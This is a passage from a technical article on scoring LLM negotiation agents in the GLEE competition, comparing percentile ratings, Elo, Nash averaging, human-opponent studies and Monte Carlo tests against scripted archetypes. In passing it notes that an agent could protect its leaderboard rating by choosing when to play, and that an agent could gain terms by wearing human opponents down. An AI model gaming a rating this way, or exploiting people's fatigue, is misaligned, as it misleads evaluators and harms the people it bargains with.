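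Percentiles show whether a payoff of zero is a good or bad result. Zero scores 0.10 in the table because most players did better. In a negotiation with no zone of agreement, two careful players both end with zero and rank above anyone who traded at a loss. Percentiles also give a $100 game as much weight as a $1,000,000 game.

Srivastava and Aqlan built their agent around the payoff distribution. In early rounds it demanded a payoff that only the top tenth of players in the same configuration and role had earned, then gradually lowered its demand to one that three-quarters of them had beaten. It also used equilibrium calculations to limit these demands and to help decide which offers to accept.

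Their first version opened by asking for less than half whenever the other side would make the final offer, as backward induction recommends. Srivastava and Aqlan call this their largest design error, because so much of the pool settles at an even split that demanding less lowers the agent's rank. When they later reran logged games with equilibrium play alone, the agent lost between 418 and 678 points per game in the part of the rerun where the log fixed every opponent's move. Always splitting evenly was no better, losing 443 to 603 points per game in the same part.

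Using the pool's payoffs as a target can also hurt an agent's results. Srivastava and Aqlan's agent at one stage refused early offers below the pool's median. This lowered its result by 18 to 31 percentile points in games where its money kept only 90% or 95% of its value each round, because the delay cancelled out the gain from a better offer. They kept the rule only for games in which the agent's money kept at least 97% of its value each round.

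The rating counts only the agent's own payoff. As Fu and colleagues point out, a deal that enlarges the total earns no extra credit, and their agent became firm in its demands and refusals as they revised it. The final version opened by asking for 55% in all 63 bargaining situations where its opening rule applied. The MIT competition also scored the value a pair created and the impression an agent left, which gave designers a reason to care about the other side.

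The correction for opponents also has a weakness, because an opponent's rating measures how much it earns, not how hard it is to earn anything against it. An agent that refuses every offer earns nothing and gets a low rating, so a correction based on ratings would treat it as weak even though nobody can earn anything against it. In one experiment by Zhang and colleagues, agents playing 38 bargaining games against hardline programs had an average adjusted percentile of only about 0.23. The sample is small and the agents may have played badly, but a low average is what we would expect if the correction did not make up for meeting a hardliner.

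### A rating that moves while the agent stands still

With a step of 0.2%, a game loses half its weight in the running rating after about 346 more games, and the last 1,000 games carry about 86% of the weight. Srivastava and Aqlan's main agent logged 35,392 bargaining games from 22 August onwards. If its step had reached the minimum, its final rating depended mostly on the last 3% of those games.

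This matters because the comparison group keeps changing. The bargaining rating of one agent, Milton, peaked at 2,431 and closed at 2,048, a drop of nearly 400 points within a day. By the formula, those ratings correspond to average percentiles of about 0.554 and 0.506. That difference of about five percentage points separated fourth place from 96th.

Milton's own play had not changed, but other players' earnings in the same configurations could still change, as could the platform's ratings of Milton's opponents. Galat and Rizoiu attribute the swing to a shift in the pool. Their four other agents moved in the same direction, which supports this explanation because luck would not usually push five agents the same way. Even with an unchanged average share of the money, Milton could have gained in some configurations and lost in others.

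The winning agent's ratings were just as unsteady. Fu and colleagues report that its bargaining rating rose from 2,332 to 2,632 under the same version of the code. Its negotiation rating fell from 2,923 to 1,844 before recovering, but they were revising the agent throughout the season, so that swing may have had several causes.

Srivastava and Aqlan's results show how much a rating can depend on the comparison group. They scored their main agent's bargaining games of 28–30 August against the old records of games between language models, without correcting for opponents, and got an average of 2,513. The same agent finished on the live leaderboard with 2,031. Both figures describe its play in the competition's last days, so most of the gap of nearly 500 points must come from the different basis for comparison.

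Under the update rule, an agent can also benefit from choosing when to play. A running rating changes only after a game, so if Milton had stopped bargaining at its peak, its bargaining rating would have stayed at 2,431. In the final six and a half hours, Galat and Rizoiu had Milton play only persuasion, the one family in which its recent games were scoring above its rating. Its persuasion rank improved from 138th on 28 August to 111th at the close, while its ranks in the other two families fell. Milton had also switched to a new persuasion policy on 28 August, so the improvement can't be attributed to the schedule alone.

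In their own experiments, Galat and Rizoiu therefore ignored the leaderboard rating and worked backwards to each game's z. They let an agent play only one game at a time in each family, so that every change in its public figures came from a known game. For example, if the running rating goes from 2,000 to 2,001.6 with a step of 0.2%, the game's rating was 2,800 and z was 0.6. Zhang and colleagues also report their results in percentile points, and they warn that a gain in these points does not correspond to a fixed number of places on a leaderboard where everyone else keeps playing.

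### Averages and regression

The simplest alternative is the mean payoff, the sum of an agent's payoffs divided by the number of games. In GLEE, the games with the most money at stake would dominate this mean. Suppose one agent gets 60% of $100, 60% of $10,000 and 45% of $1,000,000, while another gets 40%, 40% and 50%. The second has the higher mean, by almost $16,000 a game, although it did worse in two of the three games. Dividing each payoff by the sum at stake fixes this problem but does not adjust for differences in patience, information and role.

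Those differences can reverse a ranking. Suppose agent X earns 62 in easy configurations and 42 in hard ones, and agent Y earns 60 and 40. X earns 2 more in both. But if 80% of X's games are hard and 80% of Y's are easy, X averages 46 and Y averages 56.

Shapira and colleagues faced this problem because each of their language models had played only some of the configurations. They used linear regression, which estimates the contribution of each feature of a game while holding the others fixed. In its simplest form the model is

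payoff = constant + effect of configuration + effect of agent + effect of opponent + error

With enough games, the regression would recover X's advantage of 2. The researchers fitted a separate regression for each game family and each measure, and reported every model's effect relative to Gemini 1.5 Flash, which they set at zero. More complex methods predicted about as well as the linear regression.

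The regression gives each agent one effect per role, which assumes that the agent is better or worse by the same amount against every opponent. This hides cases like Mistral Large, which is a poor first bargainer on average but the best one against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A regression can include a separate effect for every pair of agents, but the evaluator must then decide how to turn the resulting table into a ranking.

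The averages also depend on how often each configuration appears. Shapira and colleagues recommend that users set these frequencies to match their own application. Someone interested in bargaining under high inflation, for example, would give more weight to games with low discount factors. GLEE's percentile rule also depends on these frequencies, because an agent can rank well in some configurations and badly in others.

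### Elo and Bradley–Terry

Chess and Go players use Elo ratings, which estimate strength from wins and losses. If agent i has rating r_i and agent j has rating r_j, the expected score of i is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((r_j − r_i)/400))

After the game, i's rating changes by K × (S − p), where S is 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss, and K is commonly 16 or 32. An agent rated 2,000 has an expected score, p, of 0.76 against one rated 1,800. With K at 32, its rating rises by about 8 points if it wins and falls by about 24 if it loses.

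GLEE's running rating similarly moves a small step towards each new result, but a bargaining game has no natural winner. If an organiser awarded the win to whichever player earned more, a player would score better by earning 30 to an opponent's 10 than by splitting 50–50, and an agent that refused every offer would draw every game.

Elo ratings also depend on the order of the games. *Auto-Research Arena* (2026), a benchmark for agents that do research on language models, deals with this by processing the same comparisons in 4,000 random orders and averaging the final ratings. The Bradley–Terry model uses the same formula for p but avoids the problem by fitting all the ratings together, so that each agent's expected number of wins equals its actual number.

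An agent that wins every game has no finite Bradley–Terry rating, because a higher rating always fits the results better. *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* (2026) therefore adds one imaginary draw against the average opponent. With that draw, an agent that wins all ten of its games against opponents rated 1,500 gets a rating of about 2,029. The opponents in that evaluation are frozen and their ratings are fixed, so earlier and later versions of an agent are measured against the same standard, which is not possible with GLEE's live pool. *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogame* (2026), which tests language models on board games, centres the ratings at 1,500 within each group of players that it compares, so a rating of 1,600 in one group does not indicate how that player would do in another.

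A single number per agent cannot describe a cycle. In rock-paper-scissors, all three choices get the same rating, so Elo predicts an even contest for every pair, although one choice always beats the other. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) reports a real cycle in Go. One version of AlphaGo beat a second version in 70% of their games. The second version beat another program, Zen, every time, and Zen beat the first version in 60% of games. Elo ratings fitted to eight programs, including these three, gave the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings.

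Balduzzi and colleagues extended Elo by giving each agent extra numbers that describe which opponents it tends to beat. The extended version picked the right favourite in all three pairings. But evaluators who want a ranking still have to reduce each agent's numbers to one. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) also points out that entrants can manipulate the extended ratings by adding copies of agents.

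### Nash averaging

Copies of an agent also distort ordinary Elo ratings. If a second Scissors joins the rock-paper-scissors pool, Rock beats two opponents, while Paper loses to two. The table shows the ratings after every agent has played every other equally often, with the two copies of Scissors drawing against each other.

| | Bradley–Terry, one Scissors | Bradley–Terry, two Scissors | Nash averaging, either pool |
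|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 1,500 | 1,592 | 0 |
| Paper | 1,500 | 1,408 | 0 |
| Scissors | 1,500 | 1,500 | 0 |

Nash averaging is Balduzzi and colleagues' remedy. Imagine two players who each pick an agent from the pool, and whose picks then play each other. The method finds an equilibrium of this picking game, and if there are several it takes the one that spreads its choices most evenly. An agent's score is its average result against the equilibrium mix:

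score(i) = Σ p(j) × A(i, j)

Here p(j) is the share of agent j in the mix, and A(i, j) measures how strongly i beats j. With one Scissors agent, each agent has a third of the mix. When the copy is added, the two Scissors agents share one third, so Rock and Paper keep the same scores.

In a pool like GLEE's, where one team can run several copies of an agent, Nash averaging would keep exact copies from affecting the other agents' scores. But it requires that one player's gain be the other's loss, and in GLEE both players can gain from a deal or lose by delay. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) notes that earlier extensions to such games don't guarantee protection against copies, and presents a method that does.

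Protection against copies has a drawback even where it works. If four out of five sellers in a real market use the same agent, a buyer should care a lot about doing well against that agent, but Nash averaging would count it only once. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* makes the same objection about tasks, because a method that ignores copies gives the evaluator no way to mark some tasks as more important. It adds that the equilibrium may depend on only a few tasks, in which case most of the data has no effect on the ranking.

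### The game of choosing an agent

A related approach keeps the actual payoffs, so it suits games in which both sides can gain. Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues, in *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, studied agents that divide a set of items which each side values differently. They treated the choice of agent as a strategy in a larger game, estimated what each agent earns against each other one, and looked for equilibria. An agent's regret is then

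regret(i) = V − u(i, mix)

where V is what the agents in an equilibrium mix earn against that mix and u(i, mix) is what agent i earns against it. An agent with zero regret is as good a choice as any when everybody else is choosing well. Because the mix comes from the equilibrium, an agent gains no credit for beating opponents that nobody would sensibly choose.

The pool contained nine language model variants, along with simple scripted agents and agents trained by reinforcement learning. OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o, both since superseded, best combined high total value with fairness and were the hardest to exploit. A rigid scripted agent called Tough exposed systematic weaknesses in the Gemini and Claude models.

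Shapira and colleagues' equilibria for users who each choose a language model show how far this approach can depart from an average. In persuasion, the two methods agree. The only equilibrium in which each user settles on one model pairs Gemini 1.5 Pro as the seller with Mistral Large as the buyer, and each had the highest average effect in its role. In negotiation, one of the two equilibria has Grok 2 as the buyer, although four other models had higher average effects in that role, because Grok 2 does well against that equilibrium's seller, Llama 3.1 405B.

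This kind of equilibrium can depend on small differences between estimates. The average effects of the top negotiation buyers are within about one point of each other, each with a margin of error of 0.6, so another batch of games could produce a different equilibrium. Smithline and colleagues measured this uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means drawing many new samples from the recorded games and repeating the analysis on each.

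Playing more games would not help when there are several equilibria. In the demand game with Firm, Fair and Soft, a population of only Fair players is an equilibrium, and Firm has a regret of 50 there. A mix of four-sevenths Firm and three-sevenths Soft is also an equilibrium, but there Firm has no regret and Fair is the worst of the three choices.

*CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of cooperation between language models, also tabulates what each model earns with each other model. But it measures every payoff against two fixed points, the payoff from the equilibrium of the underlying game and the payoff if both sides cooperate. A model's position between those points stays the same when a stronger model joins the pool, although it still depends on the partner.

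## People as opponents

An agent's rating measures how well it does against the other members of its pool, and in most of the pools described so far, those members were programs. A company that wants an agent to bargain with its customers needs to know how well the agent does against people. Researchers have included people in these evaluations in three ways, only one of which directly measures performance against them.

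The most direct design is to have people play against the agent. Researchers can also use people as a comparison group, playing the same games as the agent but only against each other. Or they can have a language model imitate a person, so that no human plays. The MIT competition that Vaccaro and colleagues ran fits none of these designs, since people only wrote the prompts.

A comparison group can be misleading about what would happen if the two sides played each other. In the demand game with Firm and Soft, two Soft players earn 30 each and two Firm players earn nothing, so Soft looks better when each type plays only its own kind. But when Soft plays Firm, Firm gets 70 and Soft gets 30.

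### Crowd workers against one model

Shapira and colleagues recruited people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to play GLEE's games against Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024. They count 3,405 players, but there may have been fewer different people, because they collected almost exactly as many games and a worker could play again after 12 hours. The games covered 195 of the 1,320 configurations. At least 1,640 were bargaining games and 1,190 were negotiations, but only about 450 were persuasion games, which take longer.

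The researchers then used the regression described earlier to compare people with the thirteen language models. The table gives each player's estimated effect on its own earnings, with Gemini 1.5 Flash set at zero.

| Role | People | Highest model | Lowest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining, first proposer | 6.6 ± 1.1 | 1.4 | −6.9 |
| Bargaining, second proposer | −17.1 ± 1.0 | 2.6 | −1.5 |
| Negotiation, seller | −26.6 ± 1.1 | 4.0 | 0 |
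| Negotiation, buyer | −14.5 ± 1.1 | 5.3 | 0 |
| Persuasion, seller | 20.5 ± 4.1 | 6.3 | −0.1 |
| Persuasion, buyer | 54.8 ± 8.9 | 28.3 | 0 |

People beat all the models in three roles, as sellers and buyers in persuasion and as first proposers in bargaining, and trailed all of them in the other three. The models that people beat in persuasion have since been replaced.

The comparison is also weak because people played only against Gemini 1.5 Flash, while the models played against all thirteen models. The regression adjusts for how tough Gemini 1.5 Flash is as an opponent on average, but it can't adjust for anything peculiar to how that model plays against people. If Gemini 1.5 Flash were unusually likely to accept claims in messages written by people, the regression would attribute the result to human skill at selling.

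The negotiation result is probably too low to be explained by poor haggling alone. If all sixteen pairs of valuations are equally common, a seller who took the entire gain from every worthwhile trade would average just 14.4% of the base amount. Human sellers came out 26.6 points below Gemini 1.5 Flash. If those points are percentages of the base amount, which fits the error figures Shapira and colleagues report, the average human seller lost money. A seller can avoid any loss by refusing to trade, so some people must have sold the product for less than it was worth to them. Confusion about the rules seems a likelier cause than weak bargaining.

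Shapira and colleagues suggest that the gap between the two bargaining roles is explained by anchoring, the tendency for the first number mentioned to pull later judgements towards it. The correlation between the opening offer and the first proposer's final payoff was 0.63 when a model made the first offer to a person, and 0.18 when a person made the first offer to a model. Squaring these correlations shows that the opening offer accounts for about 40% of the variation in payoffs in the first case and about 3% in the second.

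Impatience could produce the same pattern as anchoring. Suppose a model opens by asking for 50, 60 and 70 in three games and the human accepts each time. The correlation between the opening demand and the final split is then 1, even if the human's idea of a fair split never changed. A responder who refuses everything until the split is even would bring the correlation to zero. The openings also came from different kinds of player in the two cases. An experimenter could separate anchoring from impatience by choosing the opening demand at random and looking at the counteroffers of people who refused it.

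### Business students against GPT-5

Crowd workers are not professional negotiators. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) instead tested students who had just completed a negotiation course at an American business school. The students negotiated against GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025 and has since replaced. They knew their opponent was an AI.

In the first exercise, a student sold a property to GPT-5, and the two negotiated only the price. A deal would gain them a combined $200,000 over what they would get without one. The main analysis covers 68 sessions, balanced by who spoke first and by whether GPT-5 had private notes and a plan for each round. GPT-5 took 60.3% of the gain and the students took 39.7% (95% interval 35.5% to 44.2%). GPT-5 got the larger share both with and without the notes and plan, and the difference between those two versions could easily be due to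 chance.

Two features of the design make it hard to attribute all of this to skill. First, the student always played the seller and GPT-5 the buyer. Zhu and colleagues had no student-against-student games in this scenario, so the buyer's role may have been easier. Second, they drew the 68 sessions from the 82 that ended in a deal, which excluded seven failed negotiations in which neither side gained anything. GPT-5 gained an average of about $120,600 per deal. If the other 14 deals were similar, counting the failures would reduce its average to about $111,000 per negotiation.

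The second exercise was a negotiation over a job offer with seven issues, which students completed at home after coaching on how to trade concessions. Students and GPT-5 each played both recruiter and candidate. In 40 balanced sessions, students took 53.8% of the gain on average, but the interval runs from 44.5% to 62.9%, so either side could have had the advantage. Zhu and colleagues calculate that a sample of this size would reliably detect only a medium or large difference, so they claim only that they found no sign of one.

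The same researchers also used students as a comparison group. In another job negotiation, 23 pairs of students reached deals worth 87.4% of the maximum joint value on average. Pairs of GPT-5 agents reached 96.0% and pairs of Claude Opus 4.5 agents 80.0%, both without the notes. Because GPT-5 was negotiating with a copy of itself, its result doesn't show how it would divide the value with a student.

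### A board game with three AI opponents

People did better in a game with several players. In *Cooperate to Compete*, O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a simplified version of the board game Risk in which four players fight over twelve territories. Each player has a secret goal of controlling two particular regions, and the first to reach their goal wins. Players can negotiate in private and promise each other help or peace, but they are free to break their promises.

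Forty students and faculty members at Berkeley played 82 games, each against three AI opponents. The opponents came from a group of six models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro from February 2026, and players didn't know which models they faced. The researchers then ran the same 82 starting positions with an AI in the human's seat. People won 41.5% of their games, AI players drawn from the whole group won 22.0%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro won 44.6%. People therefore won more often than the average model in the group, but not more often than the best one. With 82 games, the human win rate has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, so people's true win rate could be higher or lower than Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

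People also negotiated differently. They promised military support in about 6 of every 100 deals, compared with 38 for the average AI player. They accepted a first proposal without a counteroffer in 56.3% of cases, compared with 79.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. O'Neill and colleagues report two different figures for the share of human negotiations that ended in a deal, 73.5% and 83.5%, both well below the AI players' 94.0%. O'Neill and colleagues also describe people as less reliable partners. People did keep fewer of their agreements than Gemini 3.1 Pro (65.4% compared with 77.7%), but the gap between people and the average AI player was small enough to be due to chance.

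The researchers used these differences to improve their agents. When they told an agent to press for better deals, as people did, its win rate rose from 22.2% to 30.9%. But all its opponents were AI players, which seldom turned down a deal. People walk away more often, so the same instruction might lose the agent allies when it plays against them.

### Similar totals from different trades

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) makes the clearest use of people as a comparison group. In its trading experiment, three players each start with ten chips of every colour. A green chip is worth $0.50 to everyone, but each player has a private value for every other colour, drawn at random between $0.10 and $1.00. If one player values blue at $0.20 and another at $0.90, the first gains $0.30 by trading a blue chip for the second's green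 one, and the second gains $0.40. Each player proposes three trades, and the others accept or refuse.

The researchers recruited 216 people to play 144 games in groups of three. The same starting positions then went to groups of GPT-4o agents, groups of Gemini 1.5 Pro agents (both models are from May 2024) and groups of Bayesian agents. No game included both people and AI. A Bayesian agent in this game is a conventional program that keeps a list of the values the other players might have, removes any that conflict with those players' decisions, and proposes the trade with the highest expected gain.

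The percentages here compare each group's total gain with the largest gain possible without making any player worse off. In games with three colours, people reached 59% of that maximum and GPT-4o reached 62%. Across all versions of the game, Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 42% to 45%, and the Bayesian agents reached 74% to 80%.

GPT-4o reached its total in a different way. People tended to propose swapping equal numbers of chips, and other people often refused. The language models offered more chips than they asked for, in some cases five for one, and other models usually accepted. The Bayesian agents asked for more chips than they offered and were often refused, but the trades that went through were good ones. When a language model gives chips away, it does little harm to the group's total because another member of the group receives them. In a mixed game, a Bayesian agent or a shrewd person could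 collect those chips instead.

Qian and colleagues also tried two newer models from 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, but left them out because they couldn't reliably propose valid trades.

### Pay, time and practice

The sums in these games are imaginary, so researchers use small real payments to make people care about the results. Shapira and colleagues paid $6 an hour plus a bonus that depended on the result and averaged another $6 an hour. The bonus for a short game was therefore very small, and one sample screen for a player dividing $10,000 listed the average as 15 cents. The average bonus rose with the imaginary stakes, but only from $3 an hour in the $100 games to $9 in the $1,000,000 games.

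Stakes this low give people a reason outside the rules to settle early. In GLEE's negotiation game, a later deal is worth as much as an early one, but someone who could earn $6 an hour on another task gives up 10 cents with every extra minute. Two minutes of haggling therefore cost them more than the average bonus. A program has no such cost. This may partly explain why people did so badly in negotiation and as second proposers. If so, an agent could look skilled just because it is slow.

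An older experiment, reported in *Be Selfish, But Wisely* (2023), had the same problem. Workers received $2 for a negotiation that the researchers expected to take ten minutes, and performing better and putting in more effort raised their chance of winning one of fifteen $10 prizes. Conversations with selfish agents ran longer, so workers who faced them earned less per hour.

Qian and colleagues made the stakes more real by paying participants what they gained in one of their two games. The average participant earned $12.24 for half an hour, including a fixed $4. Zhu and colleagues offered course credit, personal feedback and a $200 lottery for completed deals. The lottery gave students a reason to reach a deal but no reason to hold out for a better one. They cite a review of 74 experiments which found that payment size made little difference to average behaviour in bargaining.

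Another problem with human opponents is that some don't pay attention. Shapira and colleagues excluded 26.8% of the 4,652 people who started one of their games because they failed a check. Some had missed a code word in the instructions, and others couldn't answer a simple question at the end, such as what the inflation rate in their game had been. The remaining players are more careful than the people who signed up, whereas a shop's customers include inattentive people too.

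People also learn as they play, and the studies differ in how much repeat play they allowed. Zhu and colleagues allowed one deal per exercise. Qian and colleagues had each person play twice and found little change between the games. The Berkeley players took part in one to six games each, and someone in a sixth game has had time to learn how easily AI players accept a proposal. Because some people played more than once, the 82 Berkeley games also provide less independent evidence than 82 games by 82 people would. Srivastava and Aqlan could adjust their main agent over more than 117,000 games, far more than any person played in these studies.

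People may also play differently depending on whether they think the opponent is a person or an AI. The business students knew they were facing an AI, but GLEE's sample instructions called the opponent Bob and didn't mention a language model. Qian and colleagues suspect that their participants proposed even swaps partly because they expected other people to care about fairness, and that people might push harder once they recognised a generous AI. To test this, researchers could have everyone play the same agent and tell a random half that it was a person. None of these experiments did that, so the effect of this belief is still uncertain.

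### Models in place of people

People are slow and must be paid, so evaluators may want to simulate them with language models. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) describes negotiations in which simulated users accompany the agents that represent them. The presence of a user changed how the agents behaved, but the researchers warn that real users may interact with agents differently than simulated ones do.

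The studies with real people support that caution. A developer who tuned a trading agent against GPT-4o would learn that others accept most offers and often give away more than they get, but Qian and colleagues' human participants did neither. The total gains were nearly equal, so they would not have revealed the problem.

A fixed correction wouldn't solve this, because models are softer than people in some games but not in others. In the Berkeley board game, people refused more deals than the AI players did. In GLEE's bargaining games, people who responded to a model's opening offer ended up with far less than a model would have in their place. The difference could come from the game, the pay, the people or the model, and a simulated person would have to reflect the right combination of these.

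These comparisons used models with their ordinary instructions, and a model given a detailed description of a particular kind of customer might behave more like a real one. A proper test would run several agents against both real people and the imitations, then check whether the agents ranked in the same order. Matching average payoffs would not be enough, because an imitation could match the average and still rank the agents wrongly.

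### People in the GLEE Competition's pool

The share of games in the GLEE Competition's mixed pool that involve human players is unpublished. It does not appear in ACL's call for participation, *GLEE Competition* (2026), or on the competition's leaderboard, and Galat and Rizoiu report their agents' results for all opponents together.

The share of games that involved people was probably very small. A person who finished a game every five minutes, eight hours a day, for all 29 days would have played 2,784 games. A hundred people at that pace would have played about 278,000, fewer than Srivastava and Aqlan's four agents alone played.

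The 45-hour experiment that Srivastava and Aqlan ran in late August, in which each agent played about 8,000 bargaining games, also suggests that few opponents were people. About half of the opponents were disclosed as AI agents and the other half had their identities hidden, so hardly any were disclosed as human. If the platform hid the identities of people about as often as those of AI agents, people were rare among the hidden opponents too. Srivastava and Aqlan also based their minimum offer to human opponents on older laboratory research about how people react to unfair splits, rather than on games in the competition.

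With so few games against people, an agent could do very badly in them and still rank well. Suppose 1% of an agent's games are against people, and its average adjusted percentile is 0.20 in those games and 0.50 in its other games. Its overall average falls by 0.003, which lowers its rating by 24 points. That is about a tenth of the gap between two of Srivastava and Aqlan's identical bargainers.

Entrants can't fully separate their games against people from their games against programs, because the platform often hid who the opponent was. This also affects Arnold's evidence on which messages persuade buyers, since some of those buyers may have been people, though most were probably programs. The organisers can split the results more easily because people entered through a separate web page.

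To score agents separately against humans, an evaluator would need roughly 520 games per agent for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of five percentage points between two agents, assuming percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At the roughly 66 cents per game that Shapira and colleagues paid, testing both agents would cost about $690. That is cheap, but the human opponents would be playing for only a few cents. Larger stakes, experienced negotiators or a separate result for each game family would quickly raise the price.

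ANAC tests agents against people in a separate human–agent league, which completed its first full edition in August 2026 (ANAC, 2026). The league had one award for the advantage an agent gained for itself and another for subjective evaluation. An agent that gets good terms by wearing people down can therefore win the first award without winning the second.

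## Scripted opponents and Monte Carlo simulation

A thousand games against people cost about $660, or 66 cents each. A program can play a thousand games overnight for almost nothing, and it follows the same rules in every game. Developers therefore do most of their testing against archetypes, which are scripted opponents that each follow one behavioural rule, such as never conceding.

An archetype for bargaining or negotiation needs rules for what to offer and what to accept. A stubborn bargainer, for example, might always ask for 90% of the money and refuse any share below 85%. In persuasion, a seller archetype needs a rule for when to recommend the product, and a buyer archetype needs a rule for when to buy it.

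### Eleven archetypes for GLEE

Arnold wrote eleven archetypes, based partly on negotiator types in the research literature, and ran the competition agent's code against them. The agent played each archetype 400 times in each game family, for a total of 13,200 games. The table gives the agent's median score for each set of 400 games.

| Archetype | What it does | Bargaining | Negotiation | Persuasion |
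|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardliner | Makes one extreme demand and never concedes; recommends every product as a seller and never buys as a buyer | +0.002 | −1.000 | 0.000 |
| Fair splitter | Asks for an even split or a small profit and accepts anything as good; recommends honestly | +0.391 | +0.121 | 0.000 |
| Tit-for-tat | Copies the agent's latest concession; buys once it trusts the seller more than half | +0.240 | +0.050 | +0.100 |
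| Deadline exploiter | Holds an extreme position until the last rounds, then concedes sharply; recommends everything until late in the game | +0.003 | +0.019 | +0.034 |
| Random | Picks its offers and limits at random each round | +0.428 | +0.253 | +0.300 |
| Deceptive | Concedes slowly but often reverses direction; recommends half of the low-quality products | +0.082 | +0.024 | +0.250 |
| Highly impatient | Concedes fast; buys whenever the seller recommends | +0.300 | +0.087 | +0.339 |
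| Lowballer | Opens at an extreme price and concedes very slowly | +0.003 | +0.027 | 0.000 |
| Rational | Plays the theoretical optimum, assuming that both sides are equally patient | +0.478 | +0.096 | +0.350 |
| Noisy rational | Plays like the rational archetype, with random errors | +0.442 | +0.073 | +0.350 |
| Imitation language model | Concedes at a moderate pace and rounds its offers; bluffs about 30% of the time | +0.224 | +0.047 | +0.033 |

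Arnold describes zero on the bargaining scale as an even split, but the results fit better if zero means no money. The agent averaged +0.385 against the fair splitter. If zero were an even split, that score would mean the agent got far more than half of the money from an opponent that insists on half, which no agent could do. If zero means no money, the agent's +0.478 against the rational archetype is a little under half of the money.

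The three bargaining medians near zero all come from stubborn archetypes, and delay probably explains much of the loss. In games without a stated end, Arnold's agent accepts any positive offer once it reaches round 97. If its money loses 5% of its value each round, a share agreed in round 97 is worth 0.7% of what it would have been worth in round 1.

Arnold concludes that the agent's scores fall as an archetype departs from the theory behind the agent. The random archetype doesn't fit this explanation. It follows no theory, yet the agent's median against it was the third highest in bargaining and the highest in negotiation. In negotiation, the agent did worse against the rational archetype than against the random one or the fair splitter. A simpler explanation is that the agent does better against opponents that give way.

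### The simulation step by step

Arnold's test is a Monte Carlo simulation, which estimates an average result by playing many games with randomly drawn settings. For one archetype in one game family, it works like this:

1. Draw a configuration and a role for the agent at random.
2. Fix the seed, a number that starts the computer's random number generator. The same seed always produces the same sequence of random numbers, so anyone with the code can repeat the game exactly.
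3. Let the agent and the archetype play until the game ends.
4. Normalise the payoff, for example by dividing it by the sum at stake.
5. Repeat with new draws and average the results.

The average for a game family is then the mean of its eleven archetype averages.

The normalisation can greatly affect the average. In Arnold's negotiation games, every failure to trade scores −1, even when there is no zone of agreement. Suppose 40% of games have no zone of agreement and the agent averages +0.3 in the other 60%. Its overall mean is −0.4 + 0.18 = −0.22, although it did well in most games. An agent that averaged +0.6 in the games with a zone of agreement would still have an overall mean of −0.04.

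Arnold's agent shows the same pattern, with a mean of −0.251 over all negotiation games but a positive median against ten of the eleven archetypes. The exception was the hardliner, whose fixed demand rarely left the agent an acceptable price. Arnold attributes the low means to the roughly half of games that had no zone of agreement. Since the medians against the other ten archetypes were positive, fewer than half of the games against each must have scored −1.

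This also suggests that the simulated games were easier than the competition's because Arnold's simulator more often drew valuations that left room for a deal. In GLEE's grid, only six of the sixteen pairs of valuations allow both sides to gain. If each pair came up equally often, an agent facing opponents that refuse to trade at a loss could profit in at most 37.5% of games, and its median profit could not be above zero.

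### Sampling error

Another 400 games would give a slightly different average. The standard error measures the typical size of this chance variation:

standard error = s / √n

Here s is the standard deviation, which measures how widely single games vary, and n is the number of games. In Arnold's negotiation games s is close to 0.6, so 400 games against one archetype give a standard error of 0.6/20 = 0.03. The true average probably lies within about 0.06 of the measured one. Smaller differences, such as that between the agent's averages against tit-for-tat (−0.273) and the imitation language model (−0.266), mean little.

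The mean for the whole family is calculated from 4,400 games, which lowers its standard error to about 0.009 if the games are independent. If all eleven archetypes played the same 400 draws, an unlucky set with few zones of agreement would lower all eleven averages together, and the standard error of the family mean could be closer to 0.03.

#### Common random seeds

Reusing the same draws is very useful for comparing two versions of one agent. If a developer tests the old version in 400 games and the new version in another 400, the standard error of the difference is about 0.042, so an improvement of 0.05 could easily be luck. If both versions play the same 400 games with the same seeds, much of the luck cancels out. For instance, both versions score −1 in a game with no zone of agreement, so the difference is zero.

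The standard error of the difference is then

s × √(2 × (1 − ρ) / n)

where ρ is the correlation between the two versions' scores in the same game. With ρ at 0.95, the standard error falls from 0.042 to about 0.0095, and an improvement of 0.05 is clearly visible. Without common seeds, the developer would need twenty times as many games to get the same precision.

Common seeds work only while both versions use the same random numbers for the same events. If the new version takes two more rounds to reach a deal, it may use numbers in those rounds that the old version used for a later event. Developers can avoid this by giving each source of randomness its own sequence, such as one for the configuration and another for the opponent's errors.

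Zhang and colleagues compared seven strategies in each of 270,000 simulated situations, using the same random draws for each strategy. They then tested two methods of choosing a strategy, one of which received extra signals about the simulated opponent. In negotiation, the extra signals raised the score by 0.23 points on a 100-point scale (95% interval 0.16 to 0.30).

In the live competition, the same idea had an estimated effect of 1.90 percentile points, with an interval from −8.38 to 12.23. The live test was too small to show whether the signals helped, while the simulation could detect a tiny effect among invented opponents. The two results are on different scales.

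### Choosing the wrong opponents

More games reduce the error from chance but not the error from choosing unrepresentative opponents. In Arnold's bargaining results, the family mean of +0.238 has a standard error from chance of about 0.002, but the eleven archetype averages range from +0.011 to +0.467. If Arnold had drawn the archetypes at random from a large population of opponents, the variation between them would give a standard error of about 0.05, more than twenty times as large. Arnold did not draw them at random, so even 0.05 may be too low.

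Arnold's averages weight the eleven archetypes equally, but live data suggest different weights. Zhang and colleagues labelled opponents in about 298,000 live GLEE games and classed 11.0% of bargaining opponents and 44.6% of negotiation opponents as hardline. Their label covers rigid, stalling and mostly unfavourable play, so it is broader than Arnold's hardliner and could also fit the lowballer and the deadline exploiter. The table shows Arnold's means when the label is applied to the hardliner alone and when it is applied to all three archetypes, with the remaining weight spread evenly over the others.

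| Weights | Bargaining mean | Negotiation mean |
|---|---|---|
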